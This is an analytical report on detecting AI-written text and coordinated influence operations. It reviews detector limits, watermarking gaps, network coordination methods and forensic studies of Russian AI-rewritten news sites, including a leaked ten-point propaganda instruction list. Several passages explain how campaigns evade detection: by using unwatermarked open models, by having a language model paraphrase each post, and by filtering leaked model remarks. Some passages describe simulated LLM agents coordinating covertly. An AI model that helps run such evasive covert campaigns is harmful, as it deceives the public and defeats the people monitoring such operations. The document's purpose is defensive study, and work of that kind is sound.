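The same editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate and cut MAGE's by more than half, although the writers and their arguments had not changed. These detectors therefore respond partly to how polished the English is. Park and colleagues used every detector as released, so the 100% rate probably reflects a threshold not adjusted for academic writing. Binoculars had a very low false positive rate, but the manuscripts contained no known AI text, so the test didn't measure how much AI writing Binoculars would catch.

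The study can't measure how much worse the detectors perform on non-native speakers' writing, because it includes no manuscripts that native speakers wrote themselves. One author also works for the editing company. The results are still a good reason for monitors to test a detector on second-language writing before using it. A detector could wrongly flag a resident's letter to her council because she wrote it in her second language, or correctly flag it because she asked a chatbot to fix her English.

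### A limit that applies to every detector

Even the best detector will make some errors if an AI and a human could write the same text. The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how much AI and human texts differ. It is the largest gap that any test can produce between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that pass it. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

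Any detector is one such test, so its recall can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2 and a monitor accepts a false positive rate of 1%, even a perfect detector can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates gives the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Catching 90% of AI texts with a false positive rate of 1% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

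The theorem is sound, but it doesn't give the size of the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people. They found that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human web text on a simplified measure. Nobody can calculate TV directly for real writing because there are too many possible texts. The strong results of commercial detectors suggest that in 2026 TV is still large for ordinary AI text of a reasonable length. It may be much smaller for short posts from a model trained to sound like a particular group of people.

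### Pooling many posts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept this limit for a single text, but argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that monitors often have many texts from the same source. Small differences add up across texts, so the total variation distance between a set of AI texts and a set of human texts approaches 1 as the sets grow. The number of texts needed for detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving TV requires about four times as many texts.

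Suppose a weak detector flags 30% of AI posts and 10% of human posts, the largest gap that a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 allows. A single flag is weak evidence, but an AI account with 100 posts will get about 30 flags, and a human account with as many posts about 10. A monitor who selects accounts with at least 20 flags will catch about 99% of the AI accounts and wrongly select 0.2% of the human ones.

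Trokhymovych and colleagues saw a similar improvement on real Twitter bots. Their best detector for this task had an AUROC of 0.72 on single posts and about 0.97 when they averaged its scores over 20 posts from each account. However, these bots were easy to detect because they came from a 2023 collection of accounts whose own posts had revealed them as bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors may struggle with more advanced bots.

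The calculation with 100 posts also makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the posts are independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to related texts, but a monitor needs more texts when they are related. A hundred versions of one paragraph contain much less evidence than a hundred independent posts.

People also have their own writing habits. If the detector flags someone's formal second-language style 30% of the time, their account will look like an AI account, and collecting more posts will only strengthen the mistaken conclusion.

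The second assumption is that every post in the set has the same kind of author. An account that uses AI for 30 of its 100 posts will get about 16 flags (9 from the AI posts and 7 from the others), which will usually leave it below the threshold of 20. Pooling posts from several accounts could help with accounts that post rarely, but the monitor would first need evidence that the accounts belong together.

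### AI-assisted text

Many texts are written partly by people and partly by AI, so it is unclear how a detector should classify them. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 258 English essays and scientific texts that people had written with the help of current language models. The models had produced 77% of the tokens in the median text. The open version of Pangram flagged 94.2% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34.1%, although the two had performed almost equally well on fully AI-generated English text.

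Which result is better depends on whether a monitor wants to find any use of AI or only text written entirely by AI. The open version of Pangram has a separate category for AI-edited text, but only in English, because its developers lacked labelled examples in other languages.

A detector's score can still have serious consequences for a writer. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

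### How much ordinary writing involves AI

AI use is now so common that a detector flagging a text as AI-written is not strong evidence of a covert campaign. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that 24% of the pages available in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They corrected for the detectors' errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate false positives.

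| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |

Most of the growth came from sites with few important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. News is affected too. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues, who detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025.

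Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would therefore provide only modest evidence of a covert campaign. If a campaign used AI for all of its English pages, they would be about three times as likely to be flagged as ordinary English pages (100% ÷ 32.8%), and that ratio will fall as AI use spreads. The share may be different for social media posts, but the same reasoning applies. When covert campaigns are rare, most flagged texts will come from people who aren't involved in one.

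### What watermarks and labels cover

The EU's marking duty, in force since 2 August 2026, covers images, audio and video as well as text. Companies that use AI must also label content that looks authentic but isn't, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. BriefTea's news digest *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* instead gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for marking. A longer deadline for some systems would explain the difference, but the digest doesn't mention one.

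Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Other developers that signed the same EU code of practice as Anthropic will add their own watermarks. Claude's watermark will indicate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text, but nobody will be able to use it to trace the text to a person, organisation or conversation.

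Short posts are a problem for watermarking too. Watermarking slightly changes a model's choice of words, and Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said this harms quality only in very short texts. The threshold, discussed with major providers, is 200 tokens, or about 150 words. If providers leave shorter texts unmarked, the data center post and most other social media posts won't have a watermark.

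Openly downloadable models are a larger gap in watermarking. People who run a model on their own computers control the software that chooses each token, so they can leave out the step that adds the watermark. They can also keep using an older model that never had one. Sadasivan and colleagues warned in 2023 that watermarks would need to cover all the major models, because anyone planning to misuse AI could switch to one without a watermark.

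The absence of a watermark is no evidence that a person wrote a text. Watermarking may even reveal AI use by ordinary people more often than by covert operators, since a resident who asks a commercial chatbot to draft a long letter to her council has little reason to avoid the watermark.

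## Finding coordinated accounts

Evidence that accounts are coordinated usually comes from their behavior, such as sharing the same links or images or posting at the same times. This evidence can expose a campaign whether people or AI wrote the posts.

### From shared traces to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described a general method for finding such accounts, which many later studies have followed:

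1. The analyst guesses how the accounts might be working together and chooses a trace that would reveal it, such as links, images, hashtags, account names or posting times.
2. Software links each account to the items it used, leaving out accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Rare items get more weight than popular ones.
4. Every pair of accounts gets a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine, which is 1 if two accounts have the same mix of items and 0 if they have none in common.
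5. The analyst keeps only the strongest links between accounts, for example the top 1%.
6. The remaining links form clusters, and a person inspects them.

The weighting makes a large difference. Suppose 1,000 accounts discuss a data center, 500 of them share the local newspaper's story, and four share a page from an obscure website. A standard weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the item, which gives 0.69 for the newspaper story and 5.52 for the obscure page. If two accounts both shared the story but each shared a different obscure page, their similarity is 0.5 without weights and 0.02 with them. If they shared the story and the same obscure page, their similarity is 1 with or without weights.

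Pacheco and colleagues used images to look for coordinated accounts in 31,772 tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Of the three largest clusters they found, one supported the protests and two opposed them. In another test, they found six accounts that passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The group seemed to be collecting political donations from both sides. An analyst who sorted these accounts by their rhetoric would probably have put them in opposing camps.

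Choosing how many links to keep requires judgement. *Unmasking the web of deceit*, which analysed 49 million tweets from six countries, found that the usual filters did not consistently identify the accounts driving an operation.

In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), Schoch, Keller and colleagues tested a simple version of the method on covert campaigns that posed as grassroots movements, most of which Twitter had disclosed. Linking accounts that posted or retweeted the same message within one minute of each other identified 74% of the accounts in the average campaign. In the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, it identified more than 80%, with a false positive rate of about 1% among comparable users. Schoch and colleagues think hired posters leave these traces because they have little reason to put effort into original messages.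 The campaigns were also most active during office hours.

If 1% of accounts belonged to an operation, these error rates would produce slightly more false alarms than correct detections. Cluster size helps identify the false alarms, because the operation accounts formed large clusters while the ordinary users formed small ones or none.

### Combining coordination with propaganda

Finding a cluster of accounts doesn't show what they are trying to do. Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues tried to find out by adding a propaganda detector in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2022). They studied the Twitter debate before the 2019 UK general election. They took the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most and linked them by how often they retweeted the same posts, which produced seven communities.

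The researchers also gave each account a coordination score from 0 to 1, based on how far they could raise the minimum link strength before the account dropped out of the network. A classifier then labeled batches of each account's own tweets as propaganda or not, without identifying the techniques used.

The table shows average propaganda scores for four communities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are back-calculated from the published changes.

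| Community | All members | Most coordinated members |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical voters against the Conservatives | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Conservatives accusing Labour of antisemitism | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Campaigners on women's pensions | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Protesters against a tax called the loan charge | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The tax protesters were extremely coordinated, so a method that treats all coordination as suspicious would have flagged them. Their low propaganda score correctly indicated that they were not suspicious. Hristakieva and colleagues concluded that the tax protesters and the pension campaigners were harmless, and that the first two communities in the table were harmful.

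The conclusion about the tactical voters is much less convincing. Voting tactically is legal, and people can campaign for it openly. In one tweet that the classifier labelled as propaganda, a user supports Labour for the sake of green jobs and invites others to give their own reasons. The community did have the largest share of accounts suspended by Twitter, but Hristakieva and colleagues had no verified list of covert accounts to check their results against. The combined method may have found angry partisans who were campaigning openly.

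*Insights into using temporal coordinated behaviour to explore connections* (Sartori, Tardelli and colleagues, 2025) examines the same election using labels for individual techniques. It covers more than 8,500 users who had moved from one community to another and stayed there. Loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, doubt and flag-waving were among the techniques most closely associated with these moves. This association could help explain how people change sides, but it doesn't show that the techniques caused the moves or that anyone was hiding their involvement.

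### Technique labels in troll detection

*X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used accounts that Twitter had tied to state campaigns, which the UK study lacked. The data included 358 trolls, meaning accounts that pose as ordinary users for a state, from two Russian campaigns and one Chinese one. X-Troll adds four small trainable modules to a language model. Three learn to identify how writers express approval and disapproval, whether a post contains propaganda, and which propaganda technique it uses. The fourth learns directly from examples of trolls and other users.

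The full X-Troll system reached an F1 of 0.885, compared with 0.801 for the module trained directly on troll accounts. Removing any one of the other three modules lowered the score by about 5–6%. Technique labels therefore seem to help, but the examples of known trolls contributed most, and a monitor facing a new campaign has few of them. With only five examples, X-Troll scored 0.717, while the same language model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.680.

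X-Troll relied on different modules for different campaigns. The technique module had a weight of 0.43 for a Russian campaign against NATO, but 0.20 for the Internet Research Agency, the company behind the 2016 Russian operation. Tian and colleagues interpret this as a difference in strategy. However, the weights only measure how useful each module was to the classifier, not how often a campaign used a technique.

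*The Language of Influence* (2025) gives more direct evidence that style differs between states. Across two million tweets, Russian operations were mostly negative and toxic, Chinese ones were positive or emotionally neutral, and Iranian ones mixed hostility with support. These differences may help to tell one state's campaign from another's, but many ordinary users are also negative and toxic. Similarly, X-Troll wrongly flagged a genuine user, partly because a post about world politics contained the phrase "human civilization".

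### Language changed, but coordination lasted

A classifier trained on one operation's wording can also go out of date. In *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, Ferrara (2026) examined 25,076,853 tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven state campaigns, and compared five of the campaigns with matched ordinary users. The language of individual accounts had drifted from that of the 2016 Russian trolls, but the accounts still coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than the matched users. Ferrara found the same general pattern after applying the same method to twelve further groups of campaigns.

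This is the best evidence so far that a monitor should look for coordination before rhetoric. But the figure of 7 to 70 measures how tightly accounts coordinated, so it is not a likelihood ratio. If Twitter found some of these operations through their coordination, the data could also be missing operations that coordinated more loosely.

Ferrara found that the seven campaigns mostly followed scripts and rarely seemed to adjust to what worked. Ferrara warns that a future campaign would look different if its operator used a language model to adjust it constantly.

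### Can a rhetorical profile serve as a trace?

The network method works with any feature an analyst can measure, including the share of an account's posts that contain each rhetorical element. In this invented example, accounts A and B are fakes run by the same operator, and C belongs to an independent resident who opposes the data center.

| Account | Authority | Fear | Narrative | Endorsement |
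|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fake) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B (fake) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C (resident) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

To get the cosine for A and B, multiply their values for each element, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two profiles:

cosine(A,B) = (0.30 + 0.56 + 0.25 + 0.01) ÷ √(1.11 × 1.15) = 0.991

The same calculation for A and C gives 1.11 ÷ √(1.11 × 1.14), or 0.987. Both similarities are high, but the resident is almost as close to A as the other fake account is.

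The gap of 0.004 is far too small to use. With 50 posts per account, chance will often produce differences of 0.1 between two accounts with identical habits. If five fewer of the resident's posts had contained an endorsement, C's similarity to A would also have been 0.991. Errors by the software that labels the techniques would add more noise.

The similarities are so high mainly because everyone who opposes the data center talks about bills, experts and families. An analyst can remove this shared part by subtracting the average profile of local opponents, which has roughly the same effect as giving rare links extra weight. If that average is 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.15, the cosine of what remains is 0.2 for A and B and −0.2 for A and C. The near-perfect match is gone, and the small difference between the two pairs comes entirely from endorsement, where each account is only 0.05 from the average.

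To separate B from C, the monitor needs another feature that two accounts run by one operator would share but a resident wouldn't, such as the timing of posts. Suppose each account posts five times a day for 20 days, at random moments within the same 16 hours. On average, only about one pair of posts from A and B would fall within a minute of each other in total. Fifteen such pairs would be strong evidence of a connection, especially if A and C had only one or two. Real people post more after work and when news breaks, so the monitor should estimate the expected number from pairs of real residents instead of assuming random times.

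Similar posting hours are informative when accounts match each other more closely than they match ordinary users. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) compared the posting hours of the Internet Research Agency's English-language accounts with those of two other groups. The cosine similarity was 0.99 with the agency's Russian-language accounts and 0.85 with ordinary Twitter users. The match could still mean only that the people running the accounts worked in the same time zone, so the monitor would want a second kind of evidence.

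The app that an account uses to post is another possible sign of coordination. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) tested this sign with data from 43 operations that Twitter had removed between 2018 and 2021. Like links to the obscure web page in the earlier example, shared use of an obscure app with a few dozen users can suggest coordination. Twitter no longer provides this data, so outsiders often have to rely on links, text and posting times.

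Rhetoric could be more useful for finding coordinated accounts if the monitor recorded when each element appeared. If, on the same morning, A and B both stopped mentioning the engineer and started telling stories about families, and no news or public appeal explained the change, that would be better evidence of coordination than their average profiles.

### When a language model varies the posts

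Copied text is easy to detect, but a language model can word every post differently. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detection. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added fictional AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to their copy of the data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign, which is rarely possible with real operations.

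Detectors of identical text, shared links and synchronised posting worked almost perfectly on campaigns that left those traces, but no better than chance on campaigns that didn't. A detector that compared meaning did far better. It represented each message's content as a list of numbers, so it could match paraphrases and even translations. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 on campaigns that posted their message often, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

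Quieter campaigns with vaguer claims were much harder to find. The AUROC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging about 17% of the real ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another, so they were more likely to look like a campaign.

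Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which AI agents played the ordinary channels. All the detectors failed in it, largely because the ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones. The simulation exaggerates the problem because all the agents used the same model, but real posts may also become more alike as more people write with AI. Some simulated ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector mistook several of them for members of the campaign. It could make the same mistake with a real resident whom a campaign had persuaded.

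AI agents may also coordinate without detailed orders. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) describes a simulation in which ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 agents that played ordinary users. In one version the ten knew only their goal, in another they also knew their teammates, and in a third they held planning sessions.

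| | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of re-shared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents that knew their teammates did almost as well as agents that planned together. But the first column may matter more for detection, because agents that shared only their instructions already looked highly coordinated. People who independently support the same candidate might look alike too. The ordinary agents probably looked less alike than a group of genuine supporters would, because they included equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the campaign's message.

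Real campaigns are often cruder than these experiments. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated groups that relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting, so the older checks for these patterns are still worth running. But *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts adjust their posting intervals and language to resemble genuine communities.

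One approach is to ignore the text. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (2023) used only the sequence of each account's sharing activity and the reactions it received, and separated Russian trolls from ordinary users with an AUROC of 0.91. Behaviour is probably harder to imitate than wording, but the trolls in that test came from the 2016 campaign and were not AI agents.

### Campaigners, talking points and breaking news

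Suppose a group opposed to the data center publishes a model letter, and 200 members post it the evening before the council votes. Their accounts would form a tight cluster because they posted the same text and link at nearly the same time. The campaign isn't covert, because the letter is on the group's website under the organiser's name. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, note that the timing of shared links leaves it unclear when coordination becomes inauthentic. To determine whether the cluster is inauthentic, a monitor would have to look for the published letter and ask some of the members whether they posted it themselves.

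Grassroots campaigns don't always produce many identical messages. Schoch and colleagues examined a German campaign in which people posted personal messages encouraging others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Participants posted or retweeted identical messages about as rarely as ordinary users did, probably because they wrote their own. An honest campaign that gives supporters a text to copy may therefore look more suspicious than one that asks for their stories.

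Shared talking points can produce false positives even when nobody copies text. If 200 residents hear the same engineer warn about the power lines at a public meeting, many will repeat the warning in their own words. A detector that compares meaning could link them for the same reason it linked the Telegram channels relaying the same news agencies.

Breaking news can create similar timing. When the council announces its decision, hundreds of people may share the same article within minutes. In the Telegram data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, half of all forwarded messages appeared within about two hours of the original, and a tenth within about two minutes. Because quick sharing is ordinary, a monitor should give more weight to accounts that repeatedly act together on days without major news.

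Comparison with ordinary users can prevent false findings of coordination. A 2023 study claimed that thirteen states were interacting strategically in their online operations, according to USC Viterbi's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025). *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) added data from ordinary users and found no evidence of coordination between states.

*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote et al., 2025) now gives researchers better data for such comparisons. It contains posts from 26 verified campaigns and more than 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time. Researchers could label the persuasion techniques in both sets and then calculate likelihood ratios for combinations of techniques. The data center debate would still need its own comparison set, including posts from openly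 organised campaigns.

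## A forensic study of AI-written news sites linked to Russia

Coordination between accounts can expose a campaign without showing how its text was produced. Researchers have studied both the coordination and the text production of the Russian operation that Microsoft named Storm-1516. The operation has been active since at least August 2023 and spreads invented stories, mainly to weaken Western support for Ukraine.

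In a 2025 report, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 of the network's operations. In 45 of them, the story started on a disposable social media account, often in a video of a supposed whistleblower. The operators then often paid a foreign news site to repeat the story, so that pro-Russian influencers could cite a source outside Russia. One outlet, The South African, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 for an article claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers.

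Storm-1516 also relies on CopyCop, a network of fake news sites. VIGINUM counted more than 290 of them, some named after former local newspapers. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, reported over 300 new sites in 2025, including 141 that posed as French media. Most articles on CopyCop sites are real news stories that a language model has reworded. They make a site look genuine so that the operators can later use it to publish a false story.

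Both teams traced the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, largely through technical evidence. For example, one French site shared an internet address with at least eleven other sites linked to Dougan, and the operators registered 35 American-themed sites on a single day.

In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. According to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026), the data confirms that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, paid for the work. American and European authorities link the think tank to Russian military intelligence. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that the data also includes a simulation of Dougan's own program for spreading AI-written articles in bulk. The journalists could check only samples of the data,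 but one person whose email appears in it confirmed sending that email to Dougan.

### Comparing the fake sites with real newspapers

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard and colleagues compared 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites with 2,385 articles from 12 sources belonging to the publisher of Ouest-France, a large French daily. Both sets cover December 2024 to December 2025, and the researchers chose newspaper articles on subjects similar to those on the fake sites.

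| Measure | Newspapers | CopyCop sites |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Share of sentences with a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | About 10% |

The first two scores come from software that counts words on fixed lists. The subjectivity score covers the kinds of vague words that depend most on a writer's judgement. The objectivity score compares factual details, such as names, dates and amounts, with subjective wording. The CopyCop articles were also vaguer overall. A typical CopyCop article had one or two sentences with quotations, compared with about six in a typical newspaper article.

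To measure negativity, the researchers cut each article into ten parts and had three language models rate the sentiment of each part. All three rated the CopyCop articles as more negative than the newspaper articles, and a count of emotional words gave the same result. Only one of the models was trained specifically to rate sentiment, and its ratings of the CopyCop articles also became more negative towards the end, while its ratings of the newspaper articles stayed about the same. One CopyCop article reports thefts of expensive bicycles and concludes that President Macron's government ignored them and so made a critical economic situation worse.

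Icard and colleagues describe that ending as a mix of exaggeration and appeal to fear, but they did not count how often either technique appeared or how often the two appeared together. The study therefore contains broader measures of the campaign's style but no profile of its rhetoric.

### Instructions left in the articles

Language models often add a remark for whoever gave them the task, such as a note that they have kept the tone neutral. If nobody reads the output before it goes online, the remark ends up in the published article. Icard and colleagues had another language model search the CopyCop articles for such remarks, and it flagged 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites.

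In 115 articles, the text contained model output about the task itself, such as a note that the original article did not mention Macron. Such comments are about the strongest evidence of AI use that a text can provide, because a journalist would have almost no reason to write them. Another 81 articles, mostly on one site, contained a made-up identity, typically that of an expert with over 30 years of experience.

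The remaining 42 contained stray English, which is weaker evidence. One example, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is the standard text of a WordPress subscription box. Many CopyCop sites use WordPress, so the website may have added it. Without this group, the total falls to 196 articles, or 7.4%. Icard and colleagues did not check the flags against human labels and treat all these figures as approximate. Running the same search on the newspaper articles would have given a rough false positive rate.

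The 34 sites without a leak may have used AI just as much. If every site used the same software and 6% of articles contained a leak, roughly the rate excluding the made-up experts, a site with 25 articles, the median in this collection, would have about a one-in-five chance of having no leaks (0.94^25 ≈ 0.21). Smaller sites would have a higher chance.

Leaks also depend on careless operators. Recorded Future suggests that CopyCop's leaks were partly a side effect of using "uncensored" models, which are altered to no longer refuse requests. The alteration can make a model worse at following instructions. An operator with a better model, or a simple filter for phrases like "the original article", could avoid most of these leaks.

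### The ten-point checklist

A leaked remark shows that AI was involved, but a small honest website could publish one by accident too. The political content of the CopyCop leaks is what connects them to a campaign. One article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, opened with a checklist on which the model had reported its progress on ten instructions:

1. Extract the article.
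2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different, but keep the essence and the people.
4. Leave out other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Ukraine's President Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the article mentions them.
9. Write positively about Putin.
10. Leave out people whom the original doesn't mention.

Some of these instructions conflict. If the original doesn't mention Macron, the model can't both condemn him and leave him out, which may be why it sometimes added a note about the problem.

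Icard and colleagues matched the checklist to their measurements. They linked the ban on mentioning other media to the low share of quotations, the three condemnations to the subjective wording, and the focus on economic problems to the negativity. They did not test the instructions about Putin and unmentioned people. The matches make it more likely that similar instructions shaped much of the collection, but some matches are looser than others. For example, a model could follow the ban on mentioning other media by deleting "told Le Monde" and still keep the quotation.

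They also linked the first and third instructions to the repeated sentences. This link is harder to accept, because a model that reworded each article separately should rarely produce the same sentence twice. The sentences may instead repeat because the operators posted slightly different versions of one article on several sites.

The checklist is better evidence of what the operators wanted than of what the model did. It marks the condemnation of Macron as done, citing a phrase that means "we firmly oppose", but in the article that phrase is about conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears. The article is also about the Epstein scandal, the only one of 20 topics on which the CopyCop articles did not score lower for objectivity than the newspapers.

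### Identifying the model by rewriting

Recorded Future's Insikt Group had already suggested that the articles came from Llama 3, a family of Meta models that anyone can download. At a Moscow event in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, and a television interview showed a script for running models on a private computer. A leaked passage on a fake American site also gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff that Insikt Group gives for a small Llama model. But Insikt Group named two uncensored versions, Dolphin and Lexi, because they were the most popular downloads.

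Icard and colleagues tested this suggestion by having models rewrite the articles. The idea is that a model's own text is already close to the wording it would choose, so the model should change it less than it changes a person's text. They measured the change with a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of character additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the rewrite. If a 1,000-character article needs 300 replacements, the score is 0.7.

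Seven models rewrote both collections using seven prompts, such as "Polish this text in French." This produced nearly 250,000 rewrites and took about 670 hours of computing on specialised chips.

| Model | Suspected beforehand? | Did it change CopyCop articles less than newspaper articles? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Dolphin and Lexi | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes, with the largest difference |
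| Zephyr, based on Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma | No | No, it changed them more |

Because of the Mistral result, the test does not confirm the suspicion, though it would have seemed to if the researchers had tested only the three suspected models. The operators may have used Mistral as well, or Llama and Mistral may write so similarly that each changes little of the other's text. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The five positive results are also not independent, because three come from the Llama family and two from the Mistral family.

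The test also ranks only the seven models the researchers included. If an eighth model wrote the articles, one of the seven would still have shown the largest difference. Anyone who had tried only Gemma would have concluded that people wrote the articles.

The differences are averages over thousands of articles. After allowing for differences between the models, an article's collection explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, so the method is of little use for a single article. A good next step would be to test how often the method identifies the right model for French articles known to come from each of the seven models. The program in the hacked data may also show which models Dougan used.

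So far, the rewriting test links the articles to a broad group of models that includes Llama and Mistral. The evidence for Llama in particular comes more from Dougan's own remarks than from the text of the articles.

### Several explanations for the same style

As Icard and colleagues acknowledge, the study compares AI-written propaganda on fake sites with human-written journalism from a professional publisher, so the two collections differ in three ways at once. CopyCop articles may contain few quotations because an AI wrote them, because the AI was given political instructions, or because a fake newspaper has no reporters to interview anyone.

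Thin sourcing does not appear to be specific to CopyCop. Icard and colleagues cite a study of a different set of propaganda articles, which VIGINUM had identified in 2023. Only 35% of those articles cited adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream articles.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need human-written propaganda and AI-written honest news about the same events. CopyCop also allows a more direct test, because its articles are rewrites of existing ones. Researchers could give the originals to a Llama model twice, once with the whole checklist and once without the political instructions. The model and source articles would be the same, so any difference between the two versions would come from those instructions.

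The study also can't show that anyone could have found these sites from their writing, because Icard and colleagues started with sites that VIGINUM and Insikt Group had already exposed and collected whatever was still online. Repetition, for instance, is four times as common on the CopyCop sites as in the newspapers, but if 1% of the articles searched came from CopyCop sites, nearly all the articles flagged for repetition would still come from elsewhere.

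### One site before and after it adopted AI

A comparison within one propaganda site avoids some of these problems, because the operator and the purpose stay the same. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian operation. Researchers at Clemson University had connected DCWeekly to later sites that imitated defunct American newspapers (Recorded Future, 2024). DCWeekly helped spread a false story that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the story, including members of the US Congress.

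Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September, the wording became original, although the facts and images still matched articles published elsewhere. One article from that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

Later leaks showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and the US government. They also appear to have used AI to choose stories, since some articles contained a score for the original story's importance and an explanation of the score.

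Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before the drop as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out other changes at the site around the same time, such as more staff.

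The rewritten articles kept the quotations from the originals, so AI rewriting doesn't always remove them. This makes it more likely that the instructions or the choice of model caused the shortage of quotations on the French sites.

The evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics is less clear. Wack and colleagues used software that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, then calculated the *entropy* of each article:

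H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69. The average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45 after the switch.

This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but it is weak evidence about the range of the whole site. If a site published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, its average would be 0 even though it covered 28 topics. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. Because AI could add the slant, the operators could take articles from Fox News and translate Russian state media instead of relying on a few sites that already had the tone they wanted.

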